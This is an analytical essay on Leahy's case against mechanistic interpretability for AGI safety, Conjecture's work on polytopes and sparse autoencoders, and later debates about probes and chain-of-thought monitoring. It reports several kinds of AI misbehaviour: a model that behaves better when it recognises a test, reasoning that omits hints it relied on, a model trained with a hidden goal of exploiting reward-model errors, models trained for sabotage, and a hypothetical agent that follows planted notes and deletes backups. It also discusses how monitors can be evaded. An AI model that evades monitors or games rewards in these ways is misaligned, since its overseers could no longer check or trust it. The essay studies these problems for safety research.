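# Connor Leahy's case against mechanistic interpretability as a route to AGI safety, and Conjecture's change of course

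## Conjecture's interpretability research and its own verdict on it

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. In March 2023 Connor Leahy, then chief executive of the London company Conjecture, gave a talk at MIT on why this research may not make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. An AGI is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In his summary of the talk, *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (2023), Leahy claims that an AGI will do much of its thinking through its surroundings, so a model of the network alone will not be enough to reason about the AGI. He also claims that most interpretability results will make AI systems more capable without bringing them under monitoring and control.

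Leahy's company, Conjecture, works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2022, interpretability was one of its main lines of research.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in it, nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand, and the developers usually cannot say how the network gets its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. Researchers usually break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess.

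The first difficulty is choosing which parts of a network to interpret. The obvious choice is the neuron, a unit that adds up its inputs with different weights and outputs one number, its activation. Ideally, each neuron would represent one feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as fur in a picture. But many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to dog noses, metal poles and possibly boats. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do this if each feature is a direction in its activations (a particular mix of neurons) and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes limited interference because only a few features are active at once.

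If researchers could undo superposition and list every feature in a network, they could check that no feature breaks a given rule. Researchers at Anthropic hoped for this kind of "enumerative safety", according to Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022). Less ambitious uses of interpretability include monitoring a running system for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting its behavior in untested situations.

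### The polytope study

In its first large project, Conjecture asked whether neurons and directions were the wrong units of analysis. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a network of ReLU neurons acts as one linear map plus a constant on all inputs that turn on the same neurons. A ReLU neuron passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so a straight boundary separates the inputs that turn it on from those that leave it off. Once the set of active neurons is fixed, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds.

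Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and two neurons. Neuron A computes x + y − 1, neuron B computes x − y, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The network's output is A + 2B. The lines where x + y − 1 and x − y equal zero divide the plane into four regions, each with its own formula for the output.

| Neuron A | Neuron B | Network's output | A point in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
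| off | off | 0 | (0, 0.5) |
| on | off | x + y − 1 | (0, 2) |
| off | on | 2x − 2y | (0.6, 0.2) |
| on | on | 3x − y − 1 | (1.2, 0.4) |

The point (1.2, 0.4) is twice (0.6, 0.2), so the two lie in the same direction. In a purely linear network, doubling the input would double the output. Here the output goes from 0.8 to 2.2, because doubling the input crosses the boundary of neuron A. This illustrates the study's criticism of directions, which was that the same direction can have a different effect, and perhaps a different meaning, at a different strength.

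With more inputs, the regions become many-sided shapes called polytopes. Their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues labelled each polytope with a string of ones and zeros recording which neurons are on. They proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes whose linear maps are similar.

They then tested three predictions. One was that if a polysemantic direction runs through several regions that each have one meaning, grouping nearby activations should produce groups with one meaning. In both InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2, most groups did have a single subject, such as one type of animal or strings of DNA. This is weaker support than it sounds, because any small enough patch of activation space should have a single meaning, as they acknowledge, and a standard method for finding directions also produced mostly single-meaning ones.

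The second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They were, by a small but statistically clear margin that grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network. The third prediction, that scaling up an activation would change the network's classification where boundaries crowd together, held up less well, because many changes happened far out, where boundaries were sparse. Black and colleagues were "not sure" whether the gains justified giving up directions that mean the same thing everywhere.

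### The sparse autoencoder

In their other main line of work, Conjecture's researchers kept the idea that features are directions and looked for a way to find them. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published the results in December 2022 as an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few of them.

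The encoder takes a list of activations x and computes c = ReLU(Wx + b), which gives one coefficient for each dictionary entry. The decoder rebuilds the activations as Dc, where each column of the matrix D is a feature direction of length one. Training adjusts W, b and D to make this loss small:

(1/h) ‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_J|)

Here h is the number of activations in x and J is the number of dictionary entries. The first term measures how far the reconstructed activations are from the originals. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with every nonzero coefficient, and α sets its weight.

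Suppose there are two neurons and three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations are (1.2, 1.6). They could come from 1.2 units of the first feature plus 1.6 of the second, or from 2 units of the third alone. Both explanations rebuild the activations exactly, so the first term of the loss is zero for both. But the coefficients add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the explanation with a single feature.

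The penalty also tends to make the method underestimate how strongly a feature is present. A reader of the report later showed this with the example of reconstructing the number 2. If the loss is the squared error plus the size of the guess, the best guess is 1.5.

The team first tried the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions, mixed them about five at a time, and gave the autoencoder only the mixtures. It recovered the original directions almost completely, even with a dictionary up to eight times larger than necessary. This was a "slight surprise" to the team, who had thought the autoencoder might rebuild the data well and still learn the wrong features.

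The results were less clear for a small real language model with 31 million parameters. Nobody knows its true features, so the team compared dictionaries of different sizes, reasoning that two dictionaries that had both found the true features would match. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the average best match never rose above about 0.4. In the artificial data, unused entries had been a sign that a dictionary was too big, but here even a dictionary of 102,400 entries had none. The team took this as "very weak, tentative evidence" that the model had more than 100,000 features, and warned that interpreting a large model this way might cost more than training it. One author, evidently Sharkey, later regretted publishing the number, suspected that the autoencoders had needed more training, and called it "pretty silly" to have divided the penalty by J, which weakens the penalty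 as the dictionary grows.

### The retrospective of November 2022

By then, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) had already written in *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work*, published on 23 November, that most of the company's efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". This judgement covered nearly all its work, including theoretical work on language models, studies of how alignment research should proceed, an incubator for new researchers, and attempts to coordinate with other labs.

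Leahy and colleagues proposed that the clearest sign of progress in interpretability is "new affordances", concrete things that researchers can do only after a result. The polytope study failed this test, as they saw no clear way to use polytopes to interpret a network better and called their present practical utility "negligible". They also thought the team had spent too long polishing the paper. They were equally critical of a second piece of interpretability work, a post on how a capable AI might evade interpretability tools, which in their view dealt with conceptual problems rather than technical ones.

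The company would work in shorter cycles, publish rougher results sooner and build products to bring in money. Leahy and colleagues still thought a larger portfolio of research bets was best in principle, but with limited funding they narrowed their research to one "unifying agenda".

Mechanistic interpretability was part of that agenda, and the company was drafting a plan for how it would fit with the study of language models, epistemology and research tools. The retrospective singles out the interpretability team for having learned more in the previous two months than in the six before that, with several results on the way. The sparse autoencoder report, which came out about three weeks later, was presumably one of them. The harsh verdict therefore applied to the polytope work, not to the sparse autoencoder work or the field as a whole.

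The replies were mostly warm. Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, praised Conjecture's candour and broadly agreed that it had not yet done anything to "cut at the hard core of alignment". He also strongly backed faster publication, because there was "so much low-hanging fruit in mechanistic interpretability". Ben Pace found the team more competent and more focused on alignment than he had expected, but he thought its coordination efforts were misguided and feared that selling products could be "the beginning of the end". Nanda disagreed with Pace about coordination, arguing that complete frankness can destroy useful cooperation.

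The point most relevant to what happened next came from Alex Flint, who wrote that progress in alignment seems to come from long periods of staring at the problem and asked how Conjecture chose what to work on in a two-week sprint. Testing whether research produces new affordances is a good guard against self-deception, but doing so every two weeks could end a line of work that needs two years.

### The order of events

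- **November 2022:** Conjecture published its retrospective.
- **December 2022:** Its researchers published the sparse autoencoder report.
- **February 2023:** The company set out cognitive emulation, a proposal to build AI from understandable parts that reason as people do and stay within human-level limits.
- **March 2023:** Leahy gave the talk at MIT.
- **By 2 June 2023:** Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had left. A replication of their work from that day, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, describes them as "formerly at Conjecture".
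- **29 August 2023:** Leahy posted the summary of the talk, which does not mention the change of programme.

The talk cannot have turned the company away from interpretability, because the new programme was already public a month before it. The reasons given in the retrospective are weak results and a shortage of money, and they do not include either of the talk's two arguments.

Conjecture really was short of money. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was one of Conjecture's backers, had collapsed that same month. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, which two anonymous writers posted in June 2023, says that Conjecture had tried to raise a large round from funders close to the effective altruism movement, largely failed, and turned to venture capital. It also says that many interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the turn to cognitive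 emulation. Conjecture called it a "hit piece" that relied on outdated information, but agreed that its own research output had been weak. A lack of money explains why a company would cut down to one agenda, but not why that agenda left out interpretability.

A week before the retrospective, Conjecture's interpretability team had already warned in a post that its field might help developers improve their models' capabilities, and that companies might use it for "safety washing", overselling the safety of dangerous systems. At least for the political argument, then, the record does not support the cynical reading that Leahy found his arguments afterwards to justify a decision made on other grounds. The technical argument does not appear in that post, where the barriers discussed, such as non-linear or simply messy representations, all lie inside the network. The dates are consistent with Leahy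 having held the technical argument privately for months or having worked it out along with the new programme.

### What became of the sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders did far better outside Conjecture than anyone there had predicted. Sharkey supervised a follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), which presents the method as a scalable way to resolve superposition in language models. Anthropic published its own version in 2023. By April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to study sparse autoencoders and to scale them to larger models.

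It is hard to say how much of this belongs to Conjecture. An Anthropic researcher had replied under the original report that a team there was already working on something very similar. Sharkey later estimated that the report saved that line of research between 0.1 and 4 months. He also thought its uptake partly vindicated the policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results", which came directly from the retrospective.

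Later papers identified problems with sparse autoencoders. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a dictionary does not reliably split broad features into finer ones. A general feature can fail to activate on exactly the inputs that a narrower feature covers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual quality scores for sparse autoencoders are about the same on a trained network as on one with random weights, which has learned nothing. A good score is therefore poor evidence that the method has found what a network learned.

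The more damaging tests measured whether the features were useful in practice. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted directly to a network's activations, and the team gave lower priority to fundamental research on the method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple baselines could match the method at spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, though it did not rule out other uses.

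By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. In December, Google DeepMind's team made the change official in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would now choose a goal that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team describes spending months in 2024 improving the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity without learning much about whether the technique was useful, which is a lot like Conjecture's account of 2022.

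Its example of success was work at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour, partly because it could tell it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about a test and on a prompt about a real user, and subtracted that difference from its activations while it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This technique is a new affordance in Conjecture's sense, and it required almost no understanding of the network's inner workings.

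In a talk that same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called sparse autoencoders "actually pretty great" for coming up with explanations that a researcher did not expect. Probes and simple steering work better when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders are still a useful research tool, but they are far from providing a complete list of a model's features, and nothing in the 2026 debate over the method has restored the hope that they will.

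The debate is now about whether interpretability should be tested this way. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that when interpretability has to beat simple baselines on a metric, work survives because it improved the metric, not because it produced understanding. A reader of Google DeepMind's announcement had earlier made the broader point that nobody could have said in advance what Newton's or Darwin's work would be good for. The objection has some force, but Newton's theory made predictions that people could check. The problem with the sparse autoencoder in 2024 was that its scores improved and people still couldn't tell from them whether it worked.

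So Conjecture's test has held up well. Google DeepMind's team, one of the leading teams in the field, adopted something close to it three years later, after putting more resources into learning the same lesson. This history gives much less support to Conjecture's choice of programme. Google DeepMind's team applied the test and kept studying model internals with simpler tools, and the Sonnet result suggests that this work was worth continuing.

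## Why reading the network may not be enough to predict an agent

Sparse autoencoders and probes are attempts to read a network. Leahy's technical argument would still matter even if researchers could read one perfectly. He wrote it down in only a few sentences of the summary and some replies underneath, so its steps need some filling in.

An AGI acts on its surroundings, and its next action depends on how they respond. It also learns while it runs. Leahy expects it to put large parts of its thinking outside itself, for instance in notes, files and other programs. Reasoning about such a system therefore requires a model of its environment as well as its network. Leahy adds that an AGI's thinking is reflective, which presumably means that the system can examine and change how it thinks, so a model of how it learns is also necessary.

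Part of this was already circulating in November 2022, when Remmelt, another writer on AI safety, argued in messages that inspecting a system's internals cannot account for most of the effects those internals have once they interact with the outside world.

### The agent as a loop

The argument is easier to examine as a loop. At each step t, four things happen:

Action: aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ; θₜ)

Memory and environment: (mₜ₊₁, eₜ₊₁) = U(mₜ, eₜ, aₜ)

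Observation: oₜ₊₁ = O(eₜ₊₁)

Weights: θₜ₊₁ = L(θₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here θ is the network's weights, o is what the agent observes, m is the memory it keeps outside the network, and e is the rest of the environment. The policy π turns an observation and a memory into an action. The function U describes how the world and the memory change after the action, O describes what the agent observes of the world, and L describes how the weights change with experience.

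If mechanistic interpretability succeeded completely, researchers would fully understand π for the current weights and could predict what the agent would do given any observation and memory. To predict what it will do ten steps later, they would also need U, O and L. Reflection makes L harder to determine, because the agent's actions may include choosing its own training data or rewriting its learning procedure.

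Suppose an agent's weights never change and its entire policy is to read the last line of a notes file and carry it out. If that line is "keep the backups" on one company's server and "delete the backups" on another's, the same weights will produce opposite behaviour. A researcher who had worked out every computation in the network could correctly and completely describe it as doing whatever the last line says, but still could not tell whether the backups will survive. If the agent also adds to the file, for example by copying in instructions from web pages, its behaviour next week will depend on which pages it visits and who wrote them.

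### What a model of the network can still establish

The notes file proves that a network's internals alone cannot predict every outcome, but not the much stronger claim that they cannot establish safety. Leahy says in his summary that one "also" needs a model of the environment, which fits the weaker claim better.

The researcher in the example has still learned something important from the network alone. The agent obeys whatever instruction is on the last line of the file, so it is dangerous wherever strangers can write to that file.

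Some guarantees hold in every environment. Suppose the policy has an extra rule that stops the agent from issuing a delete command. A proof that π(o, m; θ) is never "delete", for any o and m, needs no model of the environment, because it covers every input the environment could supply. If the weights can change, the researcher must also show that each update preserves this property. That takes some understanding of L, but much less than predicting the weights would.

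The guarantee covers only the agent's commands, but the company wants its backups to survive. The last line might tell the agent to move them to a folder that another program empties every night. The backups would then be lost even though the agent never issued a delete command. To turn a guarantee about actions into one about outcomes, somebody has to know about the other program, which requires a model of at least part of the environment. A commenter under Leahy's summary raised a similar worry about existing AI systems, which can write and run their own software or call systems that other companies control.

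Proofs like this are a long way off for large networks anyway. In his 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Wiblin, Nanda said he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model is not deceptive. He did not expect anything else to guarantee it either, and compared it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

Catching a deceptive plan while the agent is forming it is a more realistic goal, and Leahy's argument mostly doesn't apply to it. A monitor that reads the activations at every step does not have to forecast the environment, because the agent has already received its inputs. Probes take little enough compute to be used this way. The Google DeepMind test in which they beat sparse autoencoders used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Nanda explained that the model often complied, but its activations still marked the request as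 harmful, and the probes detected this. Wiblin put the detection rate at 99.9%. Nanda thought that figure would impress people more than it should, since the probe detects a harmful request and not a harmful intention in the model, and few people had yet had a chance to try to fool it. Sharkey and colleagues also caution that probes detect correlations, which may not be what causes the behaviour. Even so, Arthur Conmy recently added probes to live deployments of Google's Gemini to detect misuse, according to the notice for his talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*.

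Such a monitor could miss the notes-file agent. When the agent deletes the backups, it is carrying out a line of text from its notes, and its activations contain no deceptive plan for a probe to find. The plan may belong to whoever wrote the line, or it may have built up over many earlier steps, in notes that each looked harmless. In this case, Leahy's point about externalised cognition holds even if the network is monitored at every step.

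### Where the agent ends

So far the example has treated the notes file as outside the agent. A commenter on Leahy's summary asked where the agent's boundary lies. People have bodies with fairly clear edges, but an AGI might be the running software, the computers, the whole data centre or even the organisation that keeps the machines on. Leahy replied, "Yep, you see the problem!" He thought studying "just the model" in isolation was tempting, but not good enough in the long term.

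This concedes more than it seems to, because if the notes file is part of the agent, a researcher who reads the weights and the file has read the agent's internals. In the example, that is enough to know what happens to the backups. The difficulty is then scale, since a capable agent's memory could extend over thousands of files and other people's software. But that is a reason to study the larger system, and the network can still be studied as part of it.

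Another commenter doubted that an AGI would split its thinking into external pieces. The commenter argued that moving data in and out of the model is slow, so it would be more efficient for an AGI to modify itself to become more intelligent. External memory and copies, on this view, might matter only for an AGI that its developers had confined. Leahy strongly disagreed, arguing that "AGI isn't magic", but he called the question a crux and allowed that he might be wrong.

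If the commenter is right, a model of the environment matters less, but that affects only half of the argument. An AGI that keeps rewriting itself is still a reflective system, and any account of its weights will soon be out of date. Interpretability researchers would have to read the network again after every change, and would still need a model of learning to predict the next changes.

A third commenter objected that the environment is text for language models, and whatever they trained on for other systems. The reply was that the argument concerned systems more general than language models. A better answer might have been that the notes file is also text, and that one can know an environment consists of text without knowing what the text will be.

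### Computational irreducibility

*The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. Astronomers can calculate the earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every moment in between. Ecologists usually cannot do this for an ecosystem, where one invasive species can change the whole system in ways nobody foresaw.

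The essay's author argues that an AGI in its environment will plausibly resemble the ecosystem. If so, the most efficient way to predict the AGI is to run it in that exact environment, and studying its circuits will not produce a reliable safety plan in the time available. As a warning, the author cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, and considers it a failure that neuroscientists predicted. Coarse models, such as those of game theory, could still give predictions that hold in new situations, but only about a few things. The author therefore prefers simple safety plans, such as limiting which actions an AGI can take.

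The replies seriously weakened this argument. A commenter named Erik pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Safety may need only the second kind of prediction. Running the system is also a poor substitute for looking inside it, because a deceptive AI's behaviour would not give it away until it had a chance to do harm.

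Erik also imagined researchers finding a computation that checks whether an AI is still in training, changing the computation's output, and seeing the AI behave very differently. Erik called this picture "unrealistically optimistic". About three years later, Anthropic's researchers did a rough version of this in their experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Beren, apparently the Beren Millidge who co-wrote Conjecture's sparse autoencoder report, disputed the comparison with neuroscience because researchers know a network's exact wiring, learning algorithm and training data. They can also read every activation at once and repeat an experiment on identical copies, whereas a neuroscientist may train mice for months and then record a tiny fraction of what matters. Another commenter, Beth, thought the same argument would rule out predicting people, who are at least as complicated, even though knowing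 someone's goals and habits allows many useful predictions. Another objection was that the concept itself turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no property. Prediction in new conditions is weak in ecology and fairly strong in chemistry, and it is hard to know in advance which field interpretability will resemble.

The author agreed with Beth and retreated to the narrower claim that even complete knowledge of a network's internals leaves its behaviour uncertain if nobody knows the environment it will face. Researchers cannot test some environments in advance, such as a world in which someone has broken RSA encryption. This is very close to Leahy's argument, and irreducibility adds little to it. The replies also apply to Leahy. Few sciences can guarantee their predictions in untested conditions, so an interpretability tool that was usually right in new environments would still be very useful.

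### The argument from complexity

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, raise an objection that would apply even to a network that never acted. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation must leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

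They also point to the field's record in their AI Frontiers essay. In one example, DeepMind researchers spent months in 2023 looking for the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that handled a specific task. The researchers found a group of neurons that seemed to be involved, but the group performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

This argument is strong against trying to explain a whole model, but weaker against trying to answer one question about it. Whether the notes-file agent checks who wrote a line is a yes-or-no question, however large the network is, although the answer could still be wrong in some rare case. Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They favour representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than single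 molecules. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment was roughly this kind of work.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) responds to the objection that neural networks are too complex to understand, without naming Hendrycks. He argues that networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. This reply is reasonable, but it does not answer Leahy, because an agent that reads web pages and edits its own notes is not a closed system, even though its network is closed while computing a single output.

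Potts is also much less confident about interpretability for safety than about interpretability in general. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals contributed to the fix. In August 2025 Potts had no safety success to cite, though the Claude Sonnet 4.5 work later that year is arguably one. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely first on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would invest in interpretability for the longer term, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

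### Reasoning that people can read

The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 look much like the systems Leahy described. They search the web, run code, keep notes for later sessions, hand tasks to copies of themselves and write out long chains of reasoning before they act. The evidence so far favours Leahy's view that capable systems would externalise their thinking over the commenter's view that slow data transfer would prevent it.

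But much of this external thinking is in plain language, so people can understand a step such as "delete the backups" without a sparse autoencoder. When an agent has to write down more of its reasoning, a researcher can learn less from its weights alone, but anyone can learn more by reading what it wrote. Conjecture's next programme, cognitive emulation, was partly an attempt to design systems with this benefit.

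In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, in favor of monitoring the reasoning that models write down. They argue that on hard enough tasks, today's models have to use written reasoning as working memory, so a monitor that reads it might detect an intention to misbehave. They call this opportunity fragile because developers could lose it by training models in ways that make the text less legible, or by adopting designs that reason in activations without writing anything down.

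A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that affected its answer. In another 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A model can easily use a hint without writing about it, so this is weaker evidence about long and difficult plans, which depend more on written reasoning. Nanda noted on the podcast that models can also infer that someone is probably monitoring their reasoning, which is another reason not to rely on the text alone.

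Leahy's argument does not rule out a narrower use of interpretability than predicting everything an agent will do. If an agent's notes describe a routine clean-up while a probe on its activations indicates deception, the mismatch is a reason to stop the agent and investigate. Noticing it does not require forecasting the environment.

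## Whether interpretability serves capabilities or oversight

Finding a mismatch between an agent's notes and its activations is useful only if somebody then stops the agent. Leahy gives political reasons to doubt that anybody will. He claims that most interpretability results will add to capabilities rather than to oversight, meaning monitoring and control. He also claims that institutions are not set up to turn down capability gains or submit to monitoring, and have no incentive to do either.

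Leahy needs both claims to conclude that the research does net harm by default. Even if every finding could help build a stronger system, the findings would do little damage if companies agreed not to use them that way. If the findings were no help in building stronger systems, the research might waste time, but it wouldn't speed up AI development. Even if both claims are true, the harm still has to outweigh any benefit to safety.

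Leahy says his opinion is more nuanced than the summary, and that much of it follows from a lack of coordination and the downsides of publishing in an adversarial environment. The same research might therefore be fine in a better-coordinated world. He also praises the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic as "brilliant, but extremely early" science with steep epistemological hurdles ahead. But he thinks such work is "at the moment" more useful to companies like Anthropic for safety-washing than for reducing existential risk.

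### The H3 language model

One of the first concrete examples of interpretability helping capabilities was the language model H3. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) wanted to improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer's attention compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model carries forward a running summary instead, so its computation grows almost in proportion to the length, but state space models at the time were worse than transformers at predicting text.

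Researchers at Anthropic had found parts of transformers called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. The Anthropic team argued that this kind of recall accounts for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. Fu and colleagues turned the idea into a test, in which a model is given a special marker followed by a letter and must produce the same letter when the marker appears again. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models, S4D and GSS, scored 36% and 7%.

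In a related task, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then reads "a" again and must output "2". The H3 layer solves this with two memories. The short-term memory holds the last few tokens, which lets the layer detect that "a" came just before "2" and pass the "2" to the long-term memory, which keeps it for the rest of the text. When the next "a" arrives, the layer multiplies the stored value by a signal that the current token matches, and outputs "2". H3 scored 100% on the first task and 99.8% on this one.

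Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better.

| Model | Attention layers (of 12) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 0 | 24.9 |
| GSS | 0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 0 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 12 | 20.6 |
| GSS hybrid | 2 | 19.8 |
| H3 hybrid | 2 | 19.6 |

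Without attention, H3 was much better than the older state space models and almost as good as a transformer. The two hybrids did best, but using H3 rather than GSS in them hardly mattered. GSS had failed the recall test badly, yet with two attention layers it came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid, presumably because the attention layers did the recalling. Interpretability also contributed only part of the design, by helping to show what state space models were missing. The components came from earlier work on those models and on a form of attention that needs less compute.

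A 2023 LessWrong post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author doubted that H3 would shorten the time to AGI by much, but took the risks of publishing more seriously because of it. A commenter replied that researchers had credited interpretability for earlier capability advances, none of which had contributed to state-of-the-art models. The commenter added that few advances last, so each case is weak evidence, and that one lasting advance could matter a great deal.

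H3 has had more lasting influence than that reply suggests. Tri Dao, one of its lead authors, later co-designed Mamba, whose layer builds on H3's. Nvidia and other companies have since released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention. The induction-head research was one early influence on this line of work, though probably not a necessary one.

Another commenter argued that any interpretability advance would mostly serve capabilities, because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and more people work on it. The best reply was that one more way to make models stronger may add little if many already exist, while a first workable method could help alignment enormously. A finding should be judged by how much it adds to each, and H3 added little to either.

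### Training models with interpretability

Goodfire, an interpretability company, deliberately uses the field's tools to improve models. In February 2026, its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* set out a plan to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. For example, a model trained on correct arithmetic written in a pirate's voice gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to break the proposed change to the model into labelled features, so that developers can keep the arithmetic and remove the pirate style. Simply deleting the directions that represent the style fails because the model learns it another way, but the company says that other algorithms work.

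The essay compares this with the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering. It predicts that models will learn from fewer examples and from feedback in plain language, both of which are capability gains. Goodfire also lists intentional design as one of two primary uses of its commercial platform.

The published results so far are about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 to find factual claims and estimate which were false. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes then scored the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning trained the model to get higher scores. Scoring with probes was about 90 times cheaper per answer than asking a larger model with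 web search to check the facts.

The complete system cut hallucinations by 58%, with no loss on standard benchmarks. Only 10 percentage points came from the model becoming less prone to hallucinate. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the text more accurate, and 13 came from fixing the flagged claims themselves. Generating 32 candidate corrections each time and keeping the one the probes rated highest contributed slightly to the total. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no extra training, cut hallucinations by roughly 31%.

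So monitoring alone was enough to get more than half of the improvement. This complicates Leahy's division between capabilities and oversight, because the same probes serve both. A model that makes fewer things up is a better product and easier to trust.

The more serious danger is that using a probe in training may make it useless as a monitor. If the probe's output determines the model's reward, the model could learn to hallucinate in ways the probe doesn't detect. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which training could not alter. According to Goodfire, the probes could still detect hallucinations in the trained model after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. That is encouraging, but hallucination in a 12-billion-parameter model is an easier case than deception in a model that detects that people are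 monitoring it.

Goodfire proposes reserving some interpretability methods for testing rather than training. It concedes that all such solutions are still hypothetical, and that tools built on a shared assumption could fail together. Goodfire also says it isn't trying to build general superintelligence, but Leahy's argument doesn't depend on its intentions, since a company that is trying to could use the same methods.

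H3 and Goodfire show that interpretability can help build stronger systems, but not that most of it will. Most interpretability papers have never led to a better or safer model. Leahy's claim about capabilities is therefore a forecast about what happens as the field improves, and Goodfire's business makes that forecast more plausible than it was in 2023.

### What companies do with what they find

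The claim about institutions is harder to test, because a company can inspect its models thoroughly and still ignore what it finds. Anthropic is the best case to examine, since Leahy named it and it has published a lot about its inspections.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model to have a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Developers often train language models to score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will rate highly and makes systematic mistakes. Anthropic's researchers taught the model about these mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others without being trained to. Three of the four teams found the goal using several techniques, including sparse autoencoders.

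The exercise could not change a release decision, because the model existed only for the test, but it does show that the company was preparing for oversight. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*) so that outsiders could try their own methods on it. Anthropic has also trained three models to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, to check whether its audits of new Claude models would catch them. Anthropic did not train these models to hide from auditors, so catching them would be weak evidence that the audits could catch a model that does hide.

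The experiment that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less able to recognise tests is more relevant, because that model was a real product. Misaligned behaviour rose as a result, and Anthropic published this finding in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release. The finding changed what the public knew about the model's good test scores, but it did not stop the launch.

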